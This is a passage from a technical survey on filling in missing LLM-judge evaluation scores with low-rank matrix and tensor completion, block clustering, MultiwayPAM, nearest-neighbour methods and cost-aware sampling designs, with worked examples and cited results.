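If the log-odds equal the answerer's ability minus the question's difficulty, the model becomes the Rasch model without its judge term. Modeling evaluation scores often requires more than one ability per answerer. Fisch and colleagues tested a model with one ability per answerer and two parameters per question, using half the scores on the MMLU benchmark. It narrowed the confidence intervals for average scores by 1.7%, compared with 10.6% for iterative SVD.

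### How many factors to keep

Adding factors never worsens the best possible fit to the observed scores, so that fit is a poor guide to how many factors to keep. For example, a two-factor model overfits the table with rows (4, 2) and (2, ?), because it can match the three observed scores exactly whatever value it predicts for the missing one.

The usual way to avoid overfitting is to fit one factor, then two, then three, and keep the number that best predicts the held-out cells. When a model starts to overfit, its error keeps falling on the cells used for fitting but rises on the held-out cells. The lowest of several held-out errors is partly luck, so the final error estimate should come from cells used neither to fit the models nor to choose the number of factors.

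*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that, on a table of results for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, held-out error was lowest at rank 2 and higher at ranks above it. This does not prove that only two factors exist, because estimating a weak third factor from limited data could add more error than it removes. The table has only 2,604 observed results, and the number of free parameters rises from 430 at rank 2 to 2,070 at rank 10.

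Extra factors can help when there is more data. Fisch and colleagues had nearly complete scores for many older models, and their gains kept growing up to rank 32, the highest they tried. With half of the new models' scores observed, confidence intervals narrowed by an average of 7.6% at rank 1, 9.2% at rank 2, 12.5% at rank 16 and 13.0% at rank 32.

### What the recovery theorems require

Candès and Recht proved that a sample of a low-rank matrix's cells can determine the rest exactly. Among all matrices that agree with the observed cells, their method picks the one with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The nuclear norm is much easier to minimize than the rank, which is impractical to minimize even for matrices with about ten rows. The method recovers the matrix with high probability if there are enough observed cells, their locations are random, and the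 factors are spread across many rows and columns.

For an n × n matrix of low rank r, the original theorem needs a number of cells proportional to n^1.2 × r × log n. Candès and Tao (2009) reduced this to n × r times a power of log n in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, and showed that no method can succeed with fewer than about n × r × log n cells. Recht (2009) proved in *A Simpler Approach to Matrix Completion* that the number of free parameters times a squared logarithm is enough.

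The logarithm is there partly because a random sample must reach every row and column. If a judge has no observed scores, nothing in the table shows how strict it is. A random 10% of a 50 × 50 matrix leaves at least one row or column empty about 40% of the time.

The requirement that factors be spread out is called incoherence. To measure it, take r perpendicular factors that span the rows' factor values, and scale each so that its squares add up to 1 over the n rows. Then add up each row's squared values across the factors:

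coherence = (n / r) × the largest of these row sums

The result is 1 if all rows carry equal weight, and n / r if some factor involves only one row. The columns must meet the same condition, and Li and colleagues impose it on every mode of their tensor.

These theorems can't be used to decide how many cells to evaluate in a typical table of judge scores. With n = 50 and r = 2, multiplying the 196 free parameters by the squared logarithm of 50 gives about 3,000 cells, more than the 2,500 in the matrix, and the theorem's constant would raise the figure further. The theorems also guarantee exact recovery from exact data, whereas judge scores contain repeat noise. They are more useful as a list of what can go wrong, and the number of cells needed has to be found by testing predictions against held-out scores.

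### A quirk in a single cell

A single odd score shows why spread-out factors matter. Suppose a 50 × 50 × 50 table of scores is perfectly additive except for one cell, where a judge mistook a joke at the end of an answerer's reply for a factual error and gave it a 1 instead of the 4 that the additive model predicts.

The exception raises the rank by at most one, because it adds a single product whose factors are zero except for one question, one answerer and one judge. These factors are as concentrated as possible, so only one cell reveals them. A random 10% sample misses that cell 90% of the time, and the observed scores are then identical to those from a table without the exception. No completion method can tell the two tables apart, so the prediction will be about 4. Candès and Recht give the matrix version of this example, a table of zeros with a single 1. Even a random sample of 90%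 of its cells contains only zeros 10% of the time.

If the sample includes the odd cell, its score is already known and gives no useful information about any other cell. It can even make predictions worse, since a flexible model may fit the surprising 1 by lowering its predictions for other cells with the same question or judge.

Testing on held-out cells is unlikely to reveal an isolated large error. A 3-point miss in one of the 112,500 unobserved cells adds only 0.00008 to the mean squared error over those cells, and it moves the answerer's average over its 2,500 scores by 0.0012 points. Such a miss is harmless for a ranking but could be serious in a safety review.

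The effect is easier to estimate if all 50 judges object to the joke. A 10% sample then includes about five of their scores, enough for a usable estimate of that answer's question × answerer term. A model with only a few factors may still miss the effect, because capturing it would take a whole factor for one answer. A separate, shrunken term for each answer works better in this case.

### Why a third mode makes completion harder

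Every matrix has a closest matrix of rank r, and the SVD finds it. A three-way table may have no closest table of a given rank. The additive table is an example. Let Q, A and J be the effects for a cell, with the overall mean included in Q, and let N be a large number. Then

N × (1 + Q/N) × (1 + A/N) × (1 + J/N) − N ≈ Q + A + J

The left side is only two products, and the approximation improves as N grows. With effects of 0.5, 1 and −0.5, the true sum is 1, and N = 100 gives 0.997. No finite N matches the whole table exactly, because an additive table with all three effects has CP rank 3. A program that fits two products will therefore keep increasing N, producing two huge products that almost cancel. *Most tensor problems are NP-hard* (2009) shows that such cases are common, since no 2 × 2 × 2 table of rank 3 has a closest table of rank 2. Penalising large factors, as in the logistic fit,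 stops this growth.

Even when a closest table exists, finding it is hard. The same paper proves that finding the best approximation by a single product is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time as tables grow. The nuclear norm offers a practical alternative for matrices, but not for three-way tables, where even computing it is NP-hard (Friedland and Lim, 2014, *Nuclear Norm of Higher-Order Tensors*).

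Efficient algorithms also need more data than one would expect from the number of parameters. The number of free parameters in an n × n × n table of fixed rank grows in proportion to n, but the efficient method in *Noisy Tensor Completion via the Sum-of-Squares Hierarchy* (2015) needs roughly n^1.5 observed cells. *Tensor Completion using Subspace Information* (2026) describes this gap as one of the field's main difficulties. *Sum-of-squares meets square loss* (2019) proves that, if a conjecture about random equations with three variables each is true, no efficient method is guaranteed to do substantially better in general.

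For n = 50, n^1.5 is about 354, and a 10% sample has 12,500 cells. Constants, logarithms and the rank all raise the requirement, but the gap is less worrying at this size than for a table with millions of rows. In practice, programs often use alternating least squares, which holds the factors of two modes fixed, finds the third mode's factors by ordinary regression, and rotates through the modes until the fit stops improving. This usually works but can get stuck, so it is wise to run it from several random starting points and compare the held-out errors.

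### How simple real scores are

The most striking evidence of low rank comes from results on whole benchmarks, not judges' scores for single answers. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reduced its data to a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled, and describes the table as effectively rank 2. Apart from the held-out test, it bases this on the parts of the table that are completely filled. In four such parts, two components explained between 91.2% and 97.6% of the variance. However, these parts are small. The one with 13 benchmarks has only 6 models, so five components would explain all of its variance.

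The first factor is general capability, and all 133 benchmarks depend on it in the same direction. The second separates long-context and coding benchmarks from agentic search and competition mathematics.

BenchPress, the paper's prediction method, first converts each percentage s to log(s / (100 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 100, and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts each score as the sum of an overall level, a model offset, a benchmark offset and the contribution of two factors fitted by alternating least squares. With half of each model's results hidden, the median absolute error was 4.6 points. For comparison, rerunning the same benchmark can shift a result by 1 to 3 points, and changing the evaluation software can shift it by more than 5.

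That accuracy is often sufficient to rank models. When two models' true results on a benchmark differed by at least five points, the completed table ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Across all pairs that weren't tied, it did so 83.8% of the time.

The paper's other headline figures need more care because they count known results as predictions with zero error. Five well-chosen benchmarks reduced the median error to 3.93 points, with the five known results included as zeros. In the test on 27 newly released models, the median error fell from 9.20 points with one known result to 2.57 with ten, but part of that drop comes from the added zeros.

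For single questions, Fisch and colleagues found that 16 or fewer components explained over half the variance in each of five datasets. Only one of the five contains scores from an LLM judge.

| Dataset | Source of the scores | Answerers |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 Turbo as judge, comparing with a baseline | 221 |
| Attributed question answering | Automatic check that the evidence supports the answer | 21 |
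| WMT24++ | MetricX, an automatic translation metric | 15, in each of 55 languages |
| MMLU | Right or wrong | 108 |
| SWE-bench | Software problem solved or not | 12 |

The finding is trivial for SWE-bench, because a table with 12 answerers cannot have more than 12 components. It is weak evidence of low-rank structure in the question-answering data, which has 21 answerers, and much stronger evidence in AlpacaEval, where 16 components are a small fraction of the 221 possible. Even so, those 16 may leave nearly half the variance unexplained. AlpacaEval also has only one judge, so it provides no evidence about how many factors distinguish judges.

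Averaging explains at least part of why benchmark scores need only two factors while single-question scores need 16. In Anand's MT-Bench data, the question × answerer variance component is about 6.5 times the answerer component. Leaving aside question effects, judge effects and noise, the answerer effect therefore makes up 13% of the variance between answerers on a single question. If each cell were an average over 100 such questions, the interaction component would shrink to a hundredth of its size, and the answerer effect would make up 94%. This would happen without any change in the answerers, so a table of averages can have an effective rank of 2 even if the underlying scores need many more factors.

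### A pretrained completion model

The methods described so far require choosing a rank, a scale and a penalty for each table. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network of about 78 million parameters that makes predictions for a new matrix without being refitted. It was trained on more than a million synthetic matrices, some of low rank and others with many gradually weaker components, with between 5% and 75% of the entries hidden. For each empty cell, it outputs a probability distribution, whose mean serves as the prediction.

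The developers tested it on four tables of benchmark results. They held out about a tenth of the models at a time, revealed each held-out model's available results on up to 15 selected tasks, and predicted its other results. They compared it with kernel ridge, a regression based on the correlations between tasks. The errors below are for predictions made with 15 tasks selected, in units of each task's standard deviation.

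| Table | Models × tasks | Cells filled | MatrixFormer RMSE | Kernel ridge RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged (nine collections) | 118 × 114 | 31.1% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| BenchPress, earlier version | 83 × 49 | 33.8% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| MTEB (text-embedding models) | 263 × 56 | 77.3% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU, by subject | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer predicted scores better than kernel ridge on the two sparse tables, about equally well on MTEB and slightly worse on the complete MMLU table. Much of its lead on the merged table comes from one unusual group of held-out models, for which kernel ridge relied on a task with only two known results. Without that group, the error was 0.602 for MatrixFormer and 0.637 for kernel ridge.

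The BenchPress row is also a reason to be cautious about the 4.6-point median error. On the earlier version of the BenchPress table, kernel ridge was hardly better than guessing each task's mean, and MatrixFormer still had an RMSE of 0.9 standard deviations. An RMSE is not directly comparable to a median error, and many of the held-out models had few known results to predict from.

None of these tables contains a judge's scores for single answers. The closest match in the paper is film ratings, where each rating is one viewer's score for one film, from 1 to 5 stars. MatrixFormer's RMSE was 0.89 stars on MovieLens 100K and 0.867 on a small Netflix dataset, where ordinary matrix factorization with user and film offsets did about as well (0.862).

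## Cluster structure: groups of questions, answerers and judges that score alike

A block model gives each question, answerer and judge only a group label, whereas the low-rank forms give each its own set of numbers. It sorts the questions, answerers and judges into a few clusters each, and predicts the same score for every cell that combines the same three clusters. If a cluster of strict judges gives a cluster of weak answerers about 1.5 on trick questions, the model predicts 1.5 for all of those cells, including the ones where nobody ran the judge.

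### The block model

Wang and Zeng (2019), in *Multiway clustering via tensor block models*, define the model as

y(q, a, j) = g(K(q), L(a), M(j)) + noise,

where K(q) is the cluster of question q, L(a) the cluster of answerer a and M(j) the cluster of judge j. A block is the set of cells where one cluster from each mode meets, and g holds the mean of each block. With five clusters per mode, a 50 × 50 × 50 table has 125 blocks with an average of 1,000 cells each. The whole model then consists of 125 means and 150 labels.

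This is the Tucker form with factors of 0 and 1 mentioned earlier. For a question in cluster 2, an answerer in cluster 4 and a judge in cluster 1, every term of the Tucker sum is zero except g(2, 4, 1) × 1 × 1 × 1, so the core is the table of block means.

Clusters are also easier to interpret than general Tucker factors. Rotating the Tucker factors and adjusting the core to match changes no predictions, so a single factor has no fixed meaning. Wang and Zeng prove that the clusters are unique, apart from the order of their labels, if no two clusters in a mode have the same means in every block.

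Their fitting procedure extends k-means, a standard algorithm that groups items around their averages. It first clusters the questions, answerers and judges separately. Then it computes the block means, moves each question to the cluster whose means best match its scores, does the same for answerers and judges, and repeats. The squared error never rises, so the procedure settles, but like alternating least squares it can settle at a local minimum, so it needs several random starts.

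### Distinct groups or gradual differences

If the scores really have block structure, the block model needs less data than a general Tucker form. Wang and Zeng's bound on its mean squared error is proportional to the number of blocks plus, for each mode, the number of items times the logarithm of the number of clusters. With 50 items and five clusters in each of the three modes, this sum is 125 + 3 × 50 × log 5, or about 366, compared with 3 × 50 × 5 = 750 for the Tucker form. The constants in these bounds are unknown, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much less data the block model needs.

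In Wang and Zeng's simulations with five true clusters per mode, the block model had a lower error than CP or Tucker fits, and the gap grew with the noise. This is expected, since a block model generated the data. On real measurements of gene activity in the brain, the block model explained 85.6% of the variance, against 57.6% for CP and 43.4% for Tucker. However, Wang and Zeng calculated the CP and Tucker figures after sorting those fits' factors into clusters, so the comparison shows which method clusters better but doesn't test whether clusters predict better than continuous factors.

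Gradual differences are a problem for clustering mainly when there are several of them. Suppose the judges' severities are spread evenly over a range of two points. Five equal clusters reduce the error from this source from 0.58 points to 0.12, which is good enough for most purposes. If the judges also differ, independently, in how much they reward detail, keeping five levels of each trait takes 25 clusters. A third trait would take 125 clusters for only 50 judges. A low-rank model needs roughly one more factor for each extra trait.

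Some patterns in judge scores look like blocks. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges supported answers from their own model family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did, which raises the scores where judge and answerer share a family. But the clusters have to be inferred from the scores, because defining them by vendor in advance would be risky. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared 29 raters of Thai bar-exam essays, including three certified human examiners, and found that the clusters did not follow model size, vendor or price.

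A held-out test can set the number of clusters, just as it can set the number of factors. In *Optimal Estimation and Completion of Matrices with Biclustering Structures*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2015) fit on a random half of a matrix's observed cells and test on the other half.

### Centroids and medoids

A block's centroid is the mean of its scores. For fixed clusters, it is the single value per block that gives the lowest squared error. But a centroid of 3.4 is not a score that any judge gave, and it is hard to tell from a list of several dozen judges what they have in common.

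A medoid is a real member of a cluster that represents the rest. Watanabe and Sun designed MultiwayPAM to find a medoid for each cluster of questions, answerers or judges. A block combines one cluster of each kind, and the method predicts every score in it using the score that the medoid judge gave the medoid answerer on the medoid question. Reading the medoid judge's prompt gives an idea of what the judges in its cluster are like.

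The drawback is that a single score, with its own noise and quirks, has to represent perhaps a thousand others. If the scores in a block scatter independently around the mean, the error from using a randomly picked cell to predict the others is typically √2 times the error from using the centroid, or 41% larger. Choosing medoids carefully can avoid much of this extra error.

### How MultiwayPAM works

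PAM stands for partitioning around medoids, an older method for ordinary lists of data points. To apply it to a tensor, Watanabe and Sun compare slices. A judge's slice holds all 2,500 of its scores, and the distance between two judges is the square root of the summed squared differences between their slices. Questions and answerers have slices of the same size. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. In each mode, choose as the first medoid the item with the smallest total distance to all the others.
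2. Add medoids one at a time. Each new medoid is the item that most reduces the total distance from every item to its nearest medoid. Once there are enough, assign each item to the nearest one.
3. Predict every cell from its block's medoid cell, and compute the distance D between the predictions and the actual table.
4. Try replacing each medoid question with each other question. With five medoids and 45 other questions, there are 225 possible swaps. For each, reassign the questions and recompute D, then carry out the best swap if it lowers D.
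5. Do the same for answerers and judges, and keep cycling through the modes. Stop when a full cycle finds no swap that lowers D.

The greedy choices in steps 1 and 2 treat the modes separately and only provide a starting point. The final solution is a local optimum in that no single swap improves it, but replacing two medoids at once might.

Watanabe and Sun tested the method on 50 questions from each of two public datasets. Many of the Truthy questions ask about common misconceptions or whether the model has a body, while Emerton contains instructions such as translation and reading-comprehension tasks. For each dataset, 50 personas served both as answerers and as judges, and GPT-4o mini played all of them. With five clusters per mode, the RMSEs between the fitted and actual scores were:

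| Dataset | Fitted value | MultiwayPAM | Tensor block model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthy | Medoid | 0.704 | 0.824 |
| Truthy | Centroid | 0.666 | 0.651 |
| Emerton | Medoid | 0.530 | 0.574 |
| Emerton | Centroid | 0.509 | 0.529 |

The block model doesn't produce medoids, so Watanabe and Sun used the item nearest to each cluster's mean slice. On Truthy, using medoids instead of centroids raised the block model's error by 27% and MultiwayPAM's by only 6%.

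The centroid result on Emerton is odd because the block model is fitted to minimize centroid error, yet MultiwayPAM, which optimizes a different objective, found clusters with a lower centroid error. The block model's solution must therefore not have been the best available, and more random starts might have reversed the result.

All of these errors measure how well the models fit scores they had already seen. They don't show that clusters are better than simpler structure, since the comparison includes no additive model. An additive model might do well on Emerton, where most of the variation came from the questions. One instruction, to write a question whose answer is "Sentence B", formed a cluster by itself and scored low with most combinations of answerer and judge, while a cluster of 27 questions scored fairly high with all of them.

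The judge clusters on Truthy are very uneven. Thirty-seven of the 50 personas ended up in one cluster, so the fitted model does not distinguish among them. A dietitian specializing in sports nutrition was the only member of another cluster. A cluster of two, with a worried nurse as its medoid, gave relatively low scores on questions like "Can you sense the pressure changes in your environment?"

### What happens when hidden scores are filled in

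To test prediction, Watanabe and Sun hid 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the scores at random. They replaced each hidden score with either 2.5, the midpoint of the scale, or a random score from 1 to 4. Then they ran both methods five times in each setting, with three, five or seven clusters per mode, and compared the centroids and medoids with the hidden scores. In most settings with up to half the scores hidden, the centroids of the older block model gave the most accurate predictions. Switching from centroids to medoids reduced accuracy less with MultiwayPAM than with the block model.

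The trouble with this design is that the methods cannot tell a fill from a real score. Watanabe and Sun's description suggests that the block means include the fills. If so, a block whose scores average 3.6 is pulled towards 2.5, and with half its cells hidden its mean becomes

0.5 × 3.6 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 3.05.

Random scores from 1 to 4 also average 2.5, so they cause the same shrinkage and add noise.

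The filled-in scores also distort the clustering. When the algorithm compares two judges cell by cell, it may compare two real scores, a real score with a filled-in one, or two filled-in scores.

| Share of scores hidden | Two real scores | One real, one fill | Two fills | Mean of a 3.6 block after filling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% | 3.49 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 3.05 |
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 81% | 2.61 |

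If every hidden score is filled with the same constant, two very different judges appear to agree perfectly on every answer where both their scores are hidden. When 90% of scores are hidden, only about 25 of the 2,500 comparisons between two judges use real scores from both.

Another weakness of medoids is that the medoid cell may itself be a fill. With 90% of the scores hidden, about 112 of 125 randomly chosen medoid cells would be fills. If the fill is always 2.5, the swap search would increase that number, because it favors medoid cells that match the rest of the table, and nine tenths of the table is 2.5s.

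The shrinkage of a block mean is easy to undo if one knows how many of its cells are fills. Subtracting their share gives (3.05 − 0.5 × 2.5) / 0.5 = 3.6. Items that the algorithm put into the wrong clusters have no such simple correction. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well clusters predict from a 10% sample, where an evaluator would save the most.

### Fitting only the observed scores

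The alternative is to leave the hidden cells out of the calculation. The program then looks for the labels and block means that minimize

Σ [y(q, a, j) − g(K(q), L(a), M(j))]²,

where the sum runs over the observed cells only. Each block mean becomes the average of the block's observed scores. For example, take a block of ten cells with observed scores of 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3 and five hidden cells. The observed scores add up to 18, so their mean is 3.6. Adding five fills of 2.5 brings the total to 30.5 and the mean down to 3.05.

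Gao and colleagues get nearly the same result with a different method. They set the hidden cells of a matrix to zero and divide the observed scores by the share of cells observed. With half the cells observed, scores of 4 and 3 become 8 and 6, and the mean of all ten cells in the block is (8 + 8 + 6 + 8 + 6) / 10 = 3.6. The larger scores offset the zeros, so the mean does not shrink. This correction is exact only on average. If six cells of the block are observed instead of five, the mean comes out too high.

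A program can also start by filling the gaps with estimates, as long as it keeps updating them. *k-POD* (2014) adapts ordinary k-means this way. It fills each gap with the current value of the item's cluster centre, clusters again, and repeats. In the block of ten cells, filling the gaps with 2.5 gives a mean of 3.05. Refilling them with 3.05 gives 3.33, the next round gives 3.46, and the mean approaches 3.6. Watanabe and Sun's procedure is like stopping after the first round.

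Medoids need two changes. The distance between two judges should be averaged over only the answers that both have scored. The medoid cells should also hold real scores, and the evaluator can run the judge on any that are missing. With five clusters per mode, that takes at most 125 calls.

k-POD leaves out the hidden cells and assigns each item to the cluster that best fits its observed values, which may not be the cluster that best fits all its values. Terada and Guan (2024), in *Some notes on the k-means clustering for missing data*, prove that k-POD can therefore find different clusters from those in the complete data, even when the gaps are completely random and the number of items grows without limit. In one simulation with two variables per item and half the values missing, the squared error of the cluster centres was 0.546 for k-POD and 0.033 for k-means on the complete data. With 50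 variables and only 10% of the values missing, the errors were much closer, at 0.117 and 0.077.

Tables of judge scores have far more gaps than that, but they also have far more cells per item. Suppose two clusters of answerers differ by 0.5 points in every cell, and single scores vary around the block means with a standard deviation of 0.65. In a table with one judge and 50 questions, a 10% sample contains about five scores per answerer. Roughly 19% of the answerers would then be assigned to the wrong cluster, even if the block means were known exactly. With 50 judges, a 10% sample contains about 250 scores per answerer, which makes a wrong assignment very unlikely.

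Small blocks remain a problem. On Truthy, the dietitian is alone in its cluster, and the block it forms with a cluster of four questions and a cluster of four answerers has 16 cells. A 10% sample misses all 16 cells 19% of the time, which leaves the block without a mean. The natural remedy is to shrink block means towards an additive prediction, with more shrinkage for blocks that have less data.

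### Fifty personas are not fifty independent judges

Watanabe and Sun's judges all use the same model, and a persona may change that model's scoring very little. In *SLMJury* (2026), switching among six personas changed Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. Prompting affected weaker models more. For example, telling LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient lowered its accuracy by 10.2 points.

Personas also tend to make the same mistakes. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave one model the roles of advocate, skeptic and domain expert, and had each check whether evidence supported a claim. Over all the datasets, the correlation between two roles' errors ranged from 0.52 to 0.86. The skeptic's errors were less correlated with the advocate's on two harder datasets, at 0.29 and 0.38.

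Such correlations determine how much evidence a panel provides. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their combined verdict is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used this formula on 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops. The average correlation was 0.36, so the 21 were worth about 2.6 independent judges. Configurations from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for different families, and a new prompt added little compared with a new family. If 50 personas of one model also had a correlation of 0.53, they would be worth 1.9 independent judges.

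A panel of different models provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put the equivalent for ten open-weight judges at 3.5, and did not find that choosing judges from different families consistently made their errors more diverse.

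Missing scores are easier to predict when judges are redundant. If 37 personas score almost alike, a few of them are enough to predict the others. But much of the apparent saving then comes from not running judges that would have added little information. Low prediction error on such a table is also weak evidence that the scores of a panel of different models can be predicted as well, because their disagreements are harder to predict.

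### Nearest neighbours: clusters without fixed borders

A judge near the border between two clusters may have more in common with some judges on the other side than with most of its own cluster. Nearest-neighbour completion avoids borders by choosing a separate set of similar judges for each judge. Consider four judges scoring four answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
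| Judge 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | ? |
| Judge 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Judge 3 | 1 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| Judge 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

To predict judge 1's score for answer 4, the program computes the mean squared difference between judge 1 and each other judge over the answers both have scored. This difference is 0.33 for judge 2, 6.5 for judge 3 and 0.33 for judge 4. With a threshold of 1, judges 2 and 4 count as neighbours, and the program predicts 3.5, the mean of their scores for answer 4. The program can choose the threshold using held-out scores.

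*N²* (Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues, 2025) provides a Python package with many variants of this method. One looks for similar columns instead of similar rows, and another averages the scores that neighbouring rows give in neighbouring columns. To correct for differences between neighbours, the doubly robust variant takes a neighbouring judge's score for the target answer, adds the target judge's score for a similar answer, and subtracts the neighbouring judge's score for that similar answer. With judge 2 as the neighbour and answer 3 as the similar answer, this gives 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Judge 2 scored answer 3 a point lower than judge 1 did, so the prediction is a point higher than judge 2's score for answer 4. If the table is additive and has no noise, this calculation is exact however much the judges differ in severity.

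The correction works best when noise is low, while averaging over many neighbouring cells works better when noise is high. The package's new variant, AutoNN, takes a weighted average of the two predictions.

Neighbours can be found only if they have enough scores in common. In a 10% sample of a 50 × 50 × 50 table, two judges have about 25 answers in common, but two answers have on average only 0.5 judges in common. We can therefore look for similar judges, but usually not for similar single answers. We can also compare whole questions or whole answerers, since each has as many cells as a judge.

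Even 25 shared answers give only a noisy measure of how differently two judges score. If two equally strict judges' scores scatter independently by 0.65 points around common values, their mean squared difference is about 0.85, and with 25 answers chance moves it up or down by about 0.24. A difference in severity of 0.4 points adds only 0.16, which would be easy to miss. Subtracting estimated question, answerer and judge effects before looking for neighbours removes such differences, so neighbours can be chosen mainly by their interactions.

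Shah and Yu (2019) prove in *Iterative Collaborative Filtering for Sparse Tensor Estimation* that a nearest-neighbour method can complete a large, low-rank n × n × n table if the chance of observing each cell is slightly higher than n^(−1.5). That again means roughly n^1.5 observed cells. Their guarantee covers the largest error in any cell, not just the average error, which matters if individual scores have consequences.

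Chin and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours on PromptEval, which holds results for 15 models on the 57 tasks of MMLU. Each model attempted each task with 100 different prompt templates, so a cell contains 100 accuracies instead of one number. They observed 30%, 50% or 70% of the cells and predicted the whole distribution of accuracies in the others. The error, measured as the largest gap between the predicted and actual cumulative distributions, fell as the observed share rose.

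PromptEval uses no LLM judge, because MMLU is multiple choice and a program can check the answers. The same method could work on judge scores if each cell held all the judges' scores for one answer. A predicted distribution would then distinguish an answer that every judge rates 2 or 3 from one that half the judges rate 1 and half rate 4, although both average 2.5.

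## Which combinations to score

Suppose judge 1 scores only answerer 1's answers, which average 4 points, and judge 2 scores only answerer 2's, which average 3. Answerer 1 may be a point better and the judges equally strict, or the answerers may be equally good and judge 2 a point stricter. Both explanations fit every observed score, but judge 1's missing scores for answerer 2 should average 3 under the first and 4 under the second. Scoring more questions with the same assignments would not show which explanation is right, because raising answerer 2's quality and judge 2's severity by the same amount changes no observed score.

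A held-out test does not reveal the problem either, because every score that could be held out comes from one of the two observed pairs, and both explanations predict those scores equally well.

The remedy is to have judge 1 also score some of answerer 2's answers. One shared answer is enough in principle but gives a poor estimate. With the MT-Bench variance components from Anand's study, two equally strict judges typically differ by 0.86 points on a single answer, even ignoring their leanings towards particular questions and answerers. Over 25 shared answers, their averages typically differ by 0.17 points.

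*Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) treats a matrix as a network in which each observed cell links its row to its column. Its completion guarantee depends on how well connected the network is and how evenly the links are spread. Connectivity also matters for pairwise verdicts. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mostly assumes that each judge's comparisons connect all the competitors, which fixes that judge's scores for them up to a constant.

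A program can check the links in an additive three-way table before anyone pays for a call. It writes one equation per planned cell and counts the independent equations. A 50 × 50 × 50 table needs 148, one for each free parameter. Low-rank models also need a minimum number of scores per judge. With r hidden factors, a judge has r unknown numbers, so it needs at least r scores even if everything about the answers is known. Pimentel-Alarcón, Boston and Nowak (2015) prove in *A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* that under uniform random sampling, the number of cells needed per column grows only with r or the logarithm of the column's length, whichever is larger.

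### Four ways to spend 12,500 calls

A budget of 12,500 calls covers 10% of the 50 × 50 × 50 table. Here are four ways to spend it:

| Pattern | Answers needed | What the scores identify |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random cells | About 2,487 | All three main effects and all two-way terms, from about five scores per pair |
| 250 whole answers, each scored by all 50 judges | 250 | Main effects, question × judge and answerer × judge; question × answerer only for the 250 answers |
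| The same five questions for every answerer, scored by all judges | 250 | Answerer, judge and answerer × judge effects, averaged over five questions; nothing about the other 45 questions |
| Round-robin, with five judges per answer in rotation | 2,500 | The same as random cells, with exactly five scores per pair |

None of these patterns separates the three-way term from repeat noise, which would take repeated calls on the same cell.

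Random cells and round-robin work well for predicting single scores, because nearly every answer has some scores from other judges. With the MT-Bench components, predicting another judge's score from five such scores can achieve an RMSE of about 0.65, if the other effects are known. For an answer that no judge has scored, the best RMSE is about 0.80, because there is no evidence of how well that answerer handled that question.

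Low-rank structure could narrow this gap. In a matrix of 2,500 answers by 50 judges, an unscored answer is an empty row, which no method can fill. In the three-way table of questions, answerers and judges, that answer's question and answerer both have scores elsewhere. Sofi and De Lathauwer (2025), in *Tensor Train Completion from Fiberwise Observations Along a Single Mode*, point out this difference and complete such tables with standard linear algebra. The data here are thin, though, because 250 answers scored by every judge, once averaged over judges, fill only 250 cells of a 50 × 50 table of questions and answerers, and a rank-2 fit to that table has 196 free parameters.

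Scoring every answerer on the same questions makes comparisons between them more precise, because question difficulty cancels out. But the five questions then have to represent all fifty.

Round-robin can also go wrong at small budgets. With one judge per answer, the rotation should start at a different judge for each answerer. Otherwise each question has only one judge, so its difficulty can't be separated from that judge's severity, although the answerers' averages remain comparable. Even with shifted starts, one judge per answer identifies only the main effects. Without a second judge's score for the same answer, an unusual score could come from the answer or from the judge's reaction to it.

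### What the answers cost

Skipping nine tenths of the judge calls doesn't skip nine tenths of the work. The total cost is

cost = Σ g(a) + Σ c(j),

where the first sum adds the price g(a) of each generated answer and the second adds the price c(j) of each judge call. If all answers cost g and all calls cost c, this becomes g × (answers generated) + c × (judge calls). The table below gives total costs in units of one judge call.

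| Price of one answer | Full table | Random 10% of cells | 250 whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127,500 | 14,987 | 12,750 |
| 10 | 150,000 | 37,370 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 375,000 | 261,200 | 37,500 |

When generating an answer costs as much as a judge call, random sampling reduces the total to 12% of the full cost. When an answer costs a hundred times as much as a judge call, as it might for an agent that works for an hour, random sampling still costs 70% of the full amount. Scoring whole answers costs 10% of the full amount, however much an answer costs.

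Between these extremes, an evaluator can generate some of the answers and have k judges score each one. Suppose the target is an answerer's average and the judges rotate evenly. For a given budget, the variance from question × answerer, three-way effects and noise is smallest at

k = √( (g / c) × (σ²_QAJ + σ²_e) / σ²_QA ).

With the MT-Bench components, the second ratio is about 1.3. The best number of judges per answer is then one when an answer costs the same as a judge call, three or four when it costs ten times as much, and about eleven when it costs a hundred times as much.

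### Rotating the judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, work out how to divide a fixed number of judge calls among a panel. Their target is the average that the whole panel would give one answerer. The answerer writes m separate answers to each of n questions, and K judges, picked at random from a panel of P, score every answer. The variance of the resulting average is

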